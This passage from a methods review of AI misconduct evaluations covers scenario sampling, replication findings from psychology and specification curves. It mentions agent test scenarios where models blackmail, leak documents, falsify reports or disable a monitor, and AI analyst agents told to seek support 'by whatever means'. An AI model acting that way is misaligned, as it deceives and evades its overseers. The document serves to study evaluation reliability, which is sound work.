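The clearest trend in the study was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict. Much of this trend came from a scenario in which a user tells an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first. This counted as misconduct because the email didn't go out in time. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the reasoning was not obviously misaligned.

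The researchers repeated the analysis without this scenario and three others in which the "misconduct" was debatable. In the more capable half of the models, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller, and the strategic share also fell. Results for the less capable half hardly changed. They published both versions, so readers can see that the trend is weak evidence about how capable models behave in other situations.

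They also list other limits. All the scenarios come from a search for misconduct, and some models' outputs expressed suspicion of a test. Fitting 12 factors into one believable story was also hard, which restricted how many scenarios they could write.

### Counting scenarios as a sample

A study with more than 600,000 runs can still depend on one scenario if it has only 11 scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a formula for the uncertainty of an average over several tasks, each run several times. It works the same way for scenarios. With S scenarios and n runs of each, the standard error of the average misconduct rate is approximately

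SE ≈ √(τ²/S + 0.25/(S·n))

τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across scenarios, and 0.25 is the largest variance that a single yes-or-no result can have. Extra runs of the same scenarios reduce only the 0.25/(S·n) term, so reducing τ²/S requires more scenarios. The table assumes that τ is 20 percentage points. Its last column shows the error a team would report if it treated every run as independent.

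| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Total runs | Standard error | Error if scenarios are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 14.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 14.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 4.6 points | 1.1 points |

With two scenarios, increasing the number of runs from 200 to 2,000 reduces the standard error by only 0.4 points, while spreading the original 200 runs over 20 scenarios reduces it by almost 9 points.

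A spread of 20 points is realistic. In Järviniemi and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs in one office email scenario and in none of 1,448 runs in another. The standard deviation of misbehaviour rates across the 11 scenarios was about 30 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 13 for o3. If Claude Haiku 4.5's 29,550 runs were independent, its average rate would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, but treating the 11 scenarios as the sample gives a standard error of about 9 points.

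Even 11 is an overcount, because some scenarios are variations on the same situation. When the researchers pooled scenarios, they gave each of n variations a weight of 1/√n, so three variations together counted as about 1.7 scenarios.

The study mainly estimates the effects of factors rather than average rates, and effects may vary less between scenarios. If researchers run every scenario both with and without a threat, differences in how tempting the scenarios are mostly cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same reasoning to compare two models on the same questions. For an effect, τ becomes the spread of the effect between scenarios, and 0.25 becomes 0.5 because both conditions add noise. If the effect varies by only 5 points, the standard error is 6.1 points with 100 runs per condition in each of two scenarios, and 5.1 points with 10 runs per condition in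 each of 20 scenarios. If the effect varies by 20 points, the figures are 15.0 and 6.7, so extra scenarios help much less when the effect varies little.

The regression assumes that each factor has the same effect in every scenario, so its intervals don't account for variation in effects between scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues say it would be more principled to let the effects vary, but they would have needed many more scenarios to get precise estimates. Their intervals are therefore probably too narrow for conclusions about scenarios they didn't test.

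### Measured costs of using few scenarios

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less precise benchmark scores become when the questions come from fewer sources. One benchmark consists of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Across random draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The effect was much weaker for software tasks, where the project a task came from explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

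In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scenarios were also not the main source of variation in scores. Some of the variation they did cause came from scenarios that were unusually hard for one model but not for others. A team that ranks models should therefore check how much the gap between them changes from scenario to scenario.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. These don't work well with very few groups, because two scenarios are too few to estimate how much scenarios vary in general. When Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling the two software projects in each draw, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the spread from earlier results on the same benchmark raised this to about 95%. A team with two scenarios could similarly use an estimate of τ from a larger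 study, if that study's scenarios are similar to its own.

### Scenarios that nobody drew at random

The formula assumes the scenarios are a random sample from a larger population, but researchers write them by hand and often keep the ones that produce misconduct. There is also no list of all possible scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu call independent sampling a modelling assumption and warn that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of scenarios.

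A team can avoid the assumption by making claims only about the scenarios it tested. The term τ²/S then drops out, and 2,000 runs over two scenarios give a standard error of about 1 point. But researchers usually want to draw conclusions about models in general. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) criticises psychologists for treating the people in a study as a sample but the stimuli (the stories, pictures or words those people see) as fixed, then drawing conclusions about stimuli they never used. This can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

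For hand-written scenarios, the calculation roughly estimates how much the average would change if the same team wrote another set in the same way. If a paper reports a misconduct rate of 40% from two scenarios and τ is about 20 points, another pair could easily give 25% or 55%. This estimate doesn't assume that either pair represents ordinary use.

Psychologists disagree about how many stimuli a study needs. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks five to ten can be enough if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations and report the result for each one. He re-examined a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. The average over 20 stories supported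 this, but nearly half showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where people may have wanted to get help for the person rather than punish him.

The chip-purchase scenario has the same problem, and reading its transcripts was more informative than adding 20 scenarios to the average would have been. Adding scenarios improves the estimate of an average, but a few well-matched scenarios may be better for testing an explanation. Both kinds of study need to report the result for each scenario and how much results would vary by chance alone.

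Predicting behaviour in scenarios that researchers did not use to develop an explanation is a harder test of that explanation. *Methodology for inferring propensities of llms* proposes this test as a way to measure progress. Suppose a team believes that goal conflict raises the odds of misconduct by half. It could publish predictions for 20 new scenarios, each with and without a conflict, before anyone runs them. Ideally, another team would write the scenarios, so that they don't share the quirks of the originals.

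## What the replication crisis showed about flexible analysis

Since about 2011, psychologists and other social scientists have learned that many published findings do not hold up when another team repeats the study. This discovery, known as the replication crisis, led to the best available measurements of how flexible analysis affects published results. They come from simulations, repeated experiments, and projects in which many teams analysed the same data. These methods measure different things, so their results have different implications for AI research.

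### False positives from four ordinary choices

Simmons and colleagues simulated small psychology experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They generated 15,000 samples for each scenario, starting with 20 people per group, and let an imaginary researcher choose among several analyses. They counted a false positive if at least one of those analyses reached p < 0.05.

| Freedom the researcher uses | False positives |
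|---|---|
| A: two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B: adding 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: controlling for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D: running three conditions and reporting any two or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Together the four choices allow 72 analyses. Because these share most of their data, they produce a false positive only about as often as 18 independent tests would. Even with a cut-off of 0.01, a researcher who uses all four choices will get a false positive 21.5% of the time.

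Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how convincing such a result can look. They reported that 20 students had listened to one of two songs, and that those who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard an instrumental (p = 0.04). Everything in this report was true, but it omitted that the full experiment had 34 students, three songs and about a dozen measures, and that the researchers checked the results after every 10 or so participants. They had also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

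The simulation shows how high the false-positive rate can go if a researcher uses all this freedom and reports whichever analysis gives a positive result, but not how many researchers do this.

### Repeating 100 published studies

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. They used the original materials where possible, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and reported every result. Of the original studies, 97 had found a significant effect. Only 35 of these effects (36%) were significant again, although about 89 should have been if the original estimates were accurate. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

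The other 64% of the findings were not necessarily false. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect an effect as large as the original one. If the true effect were half as large, the same sample would have a power of only about 39%. If all the effects were real but half the reported size, the replication rate could therefore be close to 36%. The actual pattern was less uniform. The p-values of the failed replications were spread widely and almost evenly, which suggests that many of those effects were close to zero while others held up. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those in social psychology.

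Flexible analysis is only one possible cause of the shrinkage. Journals prefer significant results, which inflates published effects even if every researcher runs a single planned test. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference reaches p < 0.05 only if it is at least 0.64 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true size. Some effects may also have shrunk because the new participants or settings differed from the originals. The project measured the total shrinkage but couldn't separate these causes.

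### Many teams, one data set

Researchers can isolate the effect of analysis choices by giving the same data to many teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds).

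This often-quoted range makes the results look more scattered than they were. The estimate of 2.93 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was almost uninformative. Of the 29 estimates, 19 were between 1.18 and 1.42. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, nine found no significant difference, and none found a significant difference in the opposite direction.

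Still, a reader who saw only one of these analyses had roughly a one in three chance of seeing a null result. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. When they compared results, one team leader noticed that controlling for a player's club and league might explain some of the null findings. This control was questionable because the data gave each player's current club, while the red cards came from his whole career. The analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of their methods did not explain the variation in results.

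Brain imaging involves a longer chain of processing steps. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine yes-or-no hypotheses about brain activity. The scans, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles* (2019), came from 108 people making risky decisions. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the hypotheses. On one hypothesis, 37% said yes, so two randomly chosen teams would have disagreed 47% of the time. According to the commentary, the yes-or-no format itself caused some of the disagreement, since teams with similar evidence can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

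Results can be more consistent with other kinds of imaging data. fNIRS measures brain activity with light. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about average effects across participants. Agreement was lower for hypotheses that had weak or inconsistent support from earlier research.

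Results varied most in the study by Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. About six in ten of the teams' conclusions rejected the hypothesis and fewer than three in ten supported it. Some teams concluded that the data could not test it.

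### Why the recorded choices explained so little

Earlier many-team projects had little success explaining why results varied. Breznau and colleagues followed every step of each team's work, expecting this to explain far more of the variation. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the factors Breznau and colleagues identified explained 2.6% of the variation and left 95.2% unexplained.

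The choices still mattered, because the teams all had the same data and the differences must have come from what they did with it. The choices may have mattered mainly in combination. Suppose a team makes two choices, each between options A and B, and estimates an effect of +0.2 if it picks the same letter twice and −0.2 otherwise. Together, the two choices completely determine the result, but neither explains any of the variation on its own, because each option leads to +0.2 half the time and −0.2 the other half.

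The list may also have left out some important choices. Balaji and colleagues report that in a study of AI analysts, about a third of 1,120 decisions did not fit the categories the researchers had drawn up. A checklist of known degrees of freedom may therefore miss much of the flexibility in a study.

The hypothesis was also open to interpretation. Engzell raised problems of hypothesis specification, measurement and causal inference. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed that these were important, but said they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Their results are good evidence about that situation, but some of the teams may have been answering different questions.

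### Were these cases unusually fragile?

Organisers of many-team projects may pick data sets likely to produce disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They gave one claim from each study, along with the original data, to at least five independent analysts. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

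Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts reached the original conclusion for 34% of the claims. Requiring unanimity makes a low figure likely. If each analyst independently had a 74% chance of reaching the original conclusion, all five would do so for 22% of claims. The actual figure was higher because the disagreements were concentrated in certain studies. For 80% of the claims, more than half of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion.

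Effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues converted the results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The average effect was 0.73 in the original analyses and 0.49 in the reanalyses, while the median fell less, from 0.43 to 0.35. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave large effects, or the new analysts may have favoured ones that gave small effects. Selection probably contributed too, because the project chose claims with statistically significant results.

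The football study looks fairly typical of this broader sample, since 69% of its teams found a significant effect and 74% of the reanalyses supported the original claims. The immigration study looks unusually fragile, since opposite conclusions were rare in the random sample. However, Aczel and colleagues may have underestimated the variation. Their analysts could read the original paper, which may have influenced their methods, and the project excluded studies whose original results it had tried and failed to reproduce. But some analysts may have looked for something new to say, which would have increased the variation.

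Experiments were more robust than observational studies. Nearly half of the experimental claims received unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. This is somewhat encouraging for AI research, which mostly uses experiments. Results were not visibly more robust when samples were large or when analysts rated their own expertise highly. More data reduces random error but doesn't determine which analysis is right.

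### AI analysts that search for support

Many-team projects take months or years to organise, but language models can now do similar work quickly. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four models analyse three data sets: the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American survey data on television news and political views. The researchers gave the agents five personas and let each agent choose its own methods. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and rejected analyses with serious flaws. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

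| Persona | Instruction | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | No expectation | 23% |
| Enthusiastic | Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support, by whatever means | 57% |

The sceptical and strongly confirmation-seeking personas differed in how often they supported the hypothesis. The gap ranged from 34 percentage points for the television data to 66 for the programming trial. The strongly confirmation-seeking persona had explicit orders to find support, so these gaps don't show the effect of a slight bias. Telling an agent to expect a true or false hypothesis made only a modest difference. Silberzahn and colleagues similarly found that human analysts' prior beliefs did little to explain their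 results.

The auditor only partly closed the gap, even though it could see every analysis an agent had tried. A journal reviewer usually sees only the final report and would probably catch less. A researcher who asks a coding assistant for the strongest evidence in favour of a hypothesis could prompt a similar search without intending to.

Detailed documentation can remove much of this freedom. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one human team from the football study and let them deviate where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original result, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference in this case.

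### What carries over to AI experiments

Selective reporting works the same way in any field. A team that tries many layers, prompts or scenarios but reports only the successful one misleads readers as the short report about the Beatles song did. Vaccaro adds that such a search can look like a robustness check. For example, a paper might report that three models from different families all show a human-like bias, which is reassuring unless the researchers picked those models and prompts from a much larger set of mixed results.

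Vague concepts probably cause similar trouble. "Sycophancy" and "self-preservation" leave at least as much room for interpretation as the immigration hypothesis did, so two careful teams could measure different things under the same name. Analysts in the many-team projects received finished data, while a steering or agent team also writes the scenarios and generates the transcripts. The spread that Aczel and colleagues found therefore does not include variation from the choice of scenario, layer or contrast.

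### Where the analogy breaks down

AI experiments take much less time to repeat than psychology studies. The Open Science Collaboration needed three years to repeat its 100 studies, but anyone with the code and an open model can often rerun a steering experiment in an afternoon. Reruns make it easy to detect results that came from random noise. They are less conclusive with commercial models because, as Vaccaro notes, a provider may change a model without changing its name.

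Being able to rerun scenarios easily also makes a successful replication less informative. If a team chose a scenario for its result, rerunning it mostly confirms what happens in that scenario. AI research could have a much higher replication rate than psychology and still give a distorted picture of how models behave in other scenarios. A second team would learn more by writing its own scenarios.

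Some AI effects, such as the 74-point rise in short-sighted choices that Hundia and colleagues reported, are also too large to have come only from trying many analyses. This is consistent with the psychology replications, in which findings with larger original effects and smaller p-values replicated more often.

Many AI papers report a rate or a gain without a significance test. The 60.7% figure is the chance of crossing a significance threshold when no effect exists, so it can't be the share of steering papers that are wrong. The halving of effects in psychology doesn't apply to AI papers either, because it partly reflects small samples and journals' preference for significant results. AI researchers choose what to publish by less explicit standards, such as whether a demonstration is striking.

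None of these studies measures how much the effects reported in steering papers are inflated, so they don't justify discounting a reported gain by half. The estimates for benchmark leaderboards discussed earlier are closer evidence, but they cover only luck in the choice of the top entry. To measure inflation in steering research, a team could rerun a random sample of published claims at their original settings on new questions, which would show how much of the reported effects came from luck. Repeating the tests with other defensible layers, contrasts and judges would then show how much depended on the researchers' choice of settings.

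## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A team can find out for itself how much its result depends on its choices by running the other defensible versions of its study and reporting them all. Social scientists have two closely related methods for this. Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs every reasonable combination of choices and shows how far the results spread. Specification curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published in 2020, adds a plot of the sorted results and a statistical test of the whole set.

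### The procedure

Two recent guides treat the methods as one: Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, and Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*. Together with the test from specification curve analysis, their instructions come to five steps:

1. List the decisions in the study and the defensible options for each.
2. Combine the options and drop the combinations that make no sense.
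3. Run every remaining combination, or a random sample if there are too many.
4. Sort the estimates by size and plot them, with a grid underneath that marks the options behind each one.
5. Shuffle the data so that no real effect remains, rerun every combination, and repeat this many times to see what curves chance alone produces.

The second step matters because two reasonable options can be unreasonable together. Short and colleagues imagine a study with three ways to measure the main variable, two ways to clean the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them, which gives 36 combinations. One cleaning rule might remove many outliers, and one model might need a lot of data. With a small sample, a researcher could defend either choice but not both.

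Linde and colleagues tried the method on a published finding that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. They varied six decisions, including which words counted as a mention of China and how many articles an outlet needed to be included. All the estimates from the 144 combinations were positive, and most of the intervals excluded zero. Simonsohn and colleagues tested a claim that hurricanes with feminine names do more damage, and found that it did not hold up under other reasonable ways of choosing the storms and modelling the damage.

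Linde and colleagues also want researchers to report the combinations that fail to run, which papers usually leave out. In a steering study, these would include the settings at which the model produces gibberish.

### Choices to tune and choices to survive

The imagined study of a steered email agent had 1,760 specifications, one for each combination of 22 layers, five multipliers, four scenarios, two judges and two metrics. Putting them all on one curve would be a mistake, because these choices have different roles in the team's claim.

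The layer and multiplier are part of the treatment, like the dose of a drug. The claim that steering works does not imply that it works at every layer, so a failure at layer 30 is not evidence against it. The team can tune the 110 combinations of layer and multiplier on separate data and keep the best one. But if steering makes the agent safer, it should do so in more than one scenario and whichever competent judge reads the transcripts. The choices of scenario, judge and metric give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 specifications, and the claim has to hold across them.

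Suppose steering truly reduces misconduct by 25 percentage points at six of the 110 settings and does nothing at the rest. Only 96 of the 1,760 specifications then contain a real effect, so the average reduction is 1.4 points and the median is zero. A reader of that curve would probably dismiss the effect, even though any team could reproduce it by tuning the layer properly. The role-vector sweep by Jeong and colleagues had this pattern, with large gains at a few layers and small gains on average.

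Averaging over all settings can also produce a spurious effect. Suppose instead that the highest multiplier breaks the agent at all 22 layers, so that it can no longer write a coherent email. If the unsteered agent misbehaves in 60% of runs, misconduct falls to zero at those 22 settings. The average reduction over all 110 settings is then 12 points, even if steering does nothing useful at any of them.

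Some choices could belong in either group, depending on the claim. If the team claims that a particular published vector works, the contrast used to build that vector is fixed. If it claims to have found the model's representation of corrigibility, vectors built from other reasonable contrasts should work too, so the analysis should vary the contrast. In both cases the team should publish the tuning sweep, since a developer will want to know how narrow the working range is.

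### The curve for the imagined study

Having fixed the layer and multiplier, the team runs the agent 100 times with steering and 100 times without it in each scenario. Both judges score all 800 transcripts with both metrics. Because a share of harmful transcripts and a severity rating have different units, the team divides each difference by the standard deviation of the scores. The results might look like this, with positive numbers for less misconduct:

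| Scenario | Judge A, share | Judge A, severity | Judge B, share | Judge B, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Leaking documents | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Falsifying a report | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Disabling a monitor | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

The first number corresponds to a fall in the blackmail rate from 60% to 35%, the only result the short version of the paper reported. On the full curve, the estimates range from −0.10 to 0.52, with a median of about 0.22. Thirteen of the 16 are positive, and seven are individually significant. Changing the judge or metric moves an estimate by about 0.1, while changing the scenario moves it by up to half a standard deviation. The team can therefore say that steering reduced blackmail and leaking under every judge and metric it tried, but it has no evidence that steering reduced attempts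 to disable the monitor.

To test the curve as a whole, the team shuffles the labels "steered" and "unsteered" among the transcripts within each scenario, keeping each transcript's four scores together. Any difference between the two groups is then due to chance. The team recalculates all 16 estimates and their average, and repeats the shuffle and calculation perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose average is at least as far from zero as the real average of 0.21.

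Shuffling accounts for the dependence among the 16 estimates. Estimates from the same transcripts are almost perfectly correlated, so the 16 carry about as much information as four independent ones. The shuffled averages would typically fall within 0.07 of zero, so a value of 0.21 would be very unlikely by chance (p of about 0.003). A formula that treated the 16 as independent would halve the typical error and make the result look far more certain than it is.

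A significant curve shows only that steering has an effect in at least one specification. In this example, blackmail and leaking provide most of the evidence. The test also treats the four scenarios as the only ones of interest. To test whether the effect would extend to new scenarios, the team can treat the average effect in each scenario as one observation. The four averages (0.46, 0.30, 0.14 and −0.05) give a p-value of about 0.14, so the data are weak evidence about other scenarios, even though they are strong evidence about these four.

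### Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows how widely results can vary across a specification curve that covers many kinds of choice. Vaccaro varied the model family, the system prompt, how far the anchor was from a plausible answer, how the prompt presented the anchor, the question, and the treatment of outliers. The usual anchoring index divides the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors. If people who first see 100 guess 220 on average, and those who first see 500 guess 400, the index is 180/400, or 0.45. Vaccaro's results ranged from strongly negative, with answers moving away from the anchor, to strongly positive.

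A spread this wide undermines general statements about anchoring in language models, but narrower statements may still hold. If one model family had a positive index under every prompt and question, and another had a negative one, the combined curve would cross zero even though each model behaved consistently. A separate curve for each model would show how much of the spread comes from real differences between them. Outlier handling, however, is purely a choice of analysis, so a result that depends on it is hard to trust.

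The winner's curse also exaggerates both ends of a long specification curve. Among 2,430 independent estimates of the same true value, the highest and lowest would each be about 3.5 standard errors from that value. The shuffled curves in the fifth step show how much spread to expect from noise.

### A specification curve in a safety study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a specification curve in one of the largest controlled studies of how scaffolds affect a model's safety. Developers often place a model inside a scaffold, a program that makes it reason in steps, review its own work or split up a task. Gringras tested six models, each with no scaffold and with three different ones, on 2,617 questions about social bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and when to refuse, for a total of 62,808 runs.

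A scaffold called map-reduce breaks a question into smaller ones, has the model answer them separately and merges the answers. It lowered the share of safe answers from 72.8% to 65.5%. The main specification curve varied the choice of benchmarks, models and scoring method, and the effect was significant in all 18 specifications. In a broader exploratory curve of 384 specifications, the effect was significant in 92.6%.

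A second scaffold has another copy of the model criticise each answer. Gringras reports a significant effect for it in 43.5% of specifications, a figure that cannot come from the smaller curve because no whole number out of 18 gives it. The estimated drop was only 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.3 points to zero, and Gringras had decided beforehand that anything within 2 points was too small to matter. With over 15,000 runs per condition, a difference that small is close to the significance cut-off, so minor choices determine whether it is significant. The sizes of the estimates are therefore more informative than the share that are significant, and 43.5% does not mean that the critic has an even chance of being harmful.

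The curve tests fewer choices than the paper's summary suggests. Gringras lists 29 choices, which would give about 5.4 billion specifications if all their options could be combined. The preregistered plan was to run between 1,000 and 2,000. The main curve varied three of the choices and the exploratory curve varied nine, so the 384 specifications do not test robustness to all 29.

This was one of ten departures from the plan. Gringras also added the sixth model, allowed the critic two rounds of revision instead of one, and removed the tools from the scaffold that reasons in steps. A configuration error halved the maximum length of scaffolded answers. The planned statistical model failed to fit reliably, so Gringras replaced it with a simpler one. Gringras says that none of these changes was made after the fact. That is hard to accept for the last one, because researchers usually discover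 that a model doesn't fit only when they try it on the data. Still, Gringras disclosed the changes, and none of them seems likely to have caused a 7-point drop.

Gringras built the test pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was one of the six models tested and had the highest safety score. Leaving Opus out changed the map-reduce effect only from −7.3 to −8.0 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on it. The ranking of the models is less secure, because the prompts and the code for reading answers may suit the style of the model that helped to write them. Gringras found one case of this on the multiple-choice tests, where the code could not read 12% of Gemini's answers when the model reasoned in steps, compared with 4% without a scaffold. Counting those answers as unsafe made the scaffold look 7 points worse for Gemini, and leaving them out removed the difference.

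### Errors that every path shares

A specification curve cannot reveal a mistake that all its specifications share. In the map-reduce result, for example, most of the tests were multiple choice, and the scaffold almost always dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The model then had to answer without seeing the options, and the scaffold had to turn the result back into a letter. Passing the options along recovered between 40% and 89% of the lost safety in the four models where Gringras could measure the recovery. All 18 specifications therefore agreed on a real drop in test scores that came largely from the change in question format.

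Gringras then gave five models the same 220 questions in both formats.

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Social bias | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 points |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |

The format moved scores on the safety tests by roughly 5 to 20 points. For sycophancy and bias, that is more than the average effect of any scaffold. Format was not among the 29 choices. Some of the difference could come from the scoring, since a judge model scored the open-ended answers and a fixed rule scored the letter answers. When a second judge rescored 200 open-ended answers, the share marked safe was 4 points lower. Gringras argues that correcting for this would strengthen the finding, but lowering the open-ended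 scores would narrow the gaps. The two largest gaps would probably remain, and the control shows no sign that open-ended scoring is generally generous.

A programming error caused an even larger false effect. In a side experiment, Gringras compared two toolkits for building agents, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and found a gap of 48 points on factual questions. One toolkit produced single-letter answers, while the other produced sentences such as "I can determine that", and the code treated the "I" as the chosen letter. Gringras found the error by reading the models' answers next to their scores, and fixing it cut the gap to 15 points. None of the 29 choices in the specification curve concerns how to extract a letter from an answer, although Gringras presents the curve as a safeguard against such bugs. A curve that varied only other choices would have shown the false gap in every specification.

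### Who decides what is defensible

The choice of analysis options largely determines the shape of a specification curve. A team can make its result look robust by including options that barely matter, and a critic can make it look fragile by including poor ones. Linde and colleagues accept that choosing which decisions to vary is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and they recommend preregistering a small set of the most important decisions.

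Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that being defensible is not enough to justify including an analysis in a multiverse. As Short and colleagues explain, an analysis is defensible if it could pass peer review on its own, but two analyses are equivalent only if a researcher has no good reason to prefer one of them. Del Giudice and Gangestad sort decisions into those with equivalent options, those where one option is better, and those where it is unclear whether the options are equivalent. Only equivalent options clearly belong on the same specification curve. They also warn that a multiverse of unjustified options can become an analytic "black hole", a phrase that Balaji and colleagues repeat.

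Judge models illustrate the difference. Suppose steering truly reduces misconduct by 20 points. With a judge that catches 90% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, the measured drop will average 17 points. With a judge that catches only 50% and has the same false alarm rate, it will average 9. The two judges are not equivalent, although a team could defend using either because published studies use judges of varying quality. Averaging their results gives 13 points, which is further from the true 20 than the better judge's 17. The team should first check both judges against human labels and leave out the weaker one. If it can't tell which is better, it can draw a separate curve for each.

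Near-duplicate specifications also distort the share that supports a claim. Suppose judge A finds a significant effect in all eight combinations of scenario and metric, and judge B finds none, so half the specifications support the claim. If the team adds three slightly reworded prompts for judge A that give the same verdicts, support rises to 32 of 40, or 80%, without any new evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues ask for specifications that are not redundant, but no sharp line separates a rewording from a new judge. Reporting results separately for each option helps, because duplicates then add rows without changing the others.

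Even without duplicates, a curve gives every specification the same weight, so a scenario that agents meet every day counts as much as one they might meet once a year. Opposite effects can also cancel out. In Gringras's sycophancy test, map-reduce raised the average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion by only 2.5 points, but the share fell from 49% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11% to 30% for Llama 4. Vaccaro suggests deciding in advance how to combine the results, and one option is to report the worst case. That seems right for many safety claims. In the imagined study, the worst case is the monitor scenario, where steering did not help.

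### Multiverses built by AI agents

The main practical objection to multiverse analysis used to be its cost, because each extra decision multiplies the number of analyses and someone had to program them all. AI agents now do much of this work cheaply.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about stock trading on the same data, at a total cost of $1,558. For the hypothesis about trading volume, 95% of the variance in the estimates came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it, but mostly because the agents copied those reports. The agents also considered a narrower range of methods than human researchers had.

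Gao and Xiao therefore gave each agent a specific task in their second design, instead of relying on many agents to find the options by chance. One agent lists the choices in a published paper, another rejects invalid options before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the remaining options, and a fourth checks the code. They applied this design to ten papers from a management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates, which usually kept the published direction but often lost significance. For one paper with a randomised design, 77% of the valid specifications had the published sign, and none was significant under the method that the agents considered appropriate. Five of the papers included a robustness claim that their own data did not support.

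Screening the options before seeing results removes one opportunity for bias, but it also means that a language model decides which options are defensible. In three of the ten cases, the screening agent rejected the original paper's main choice. It may have been right, but the low survival rates depend on such decisions, and a specialist in each field might have decided differently.

When multiverses take little effort to run, p-hacking also becomes easier. In a review of earlier work, *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that an AI-made multiverse gives a researcher many outcomes from which to pick the preferred one, and that many poorly justified alternatives can obscure a meaningful effect. A reader who sees only the chosen analysis is unlikely to notice that it was selected this way.

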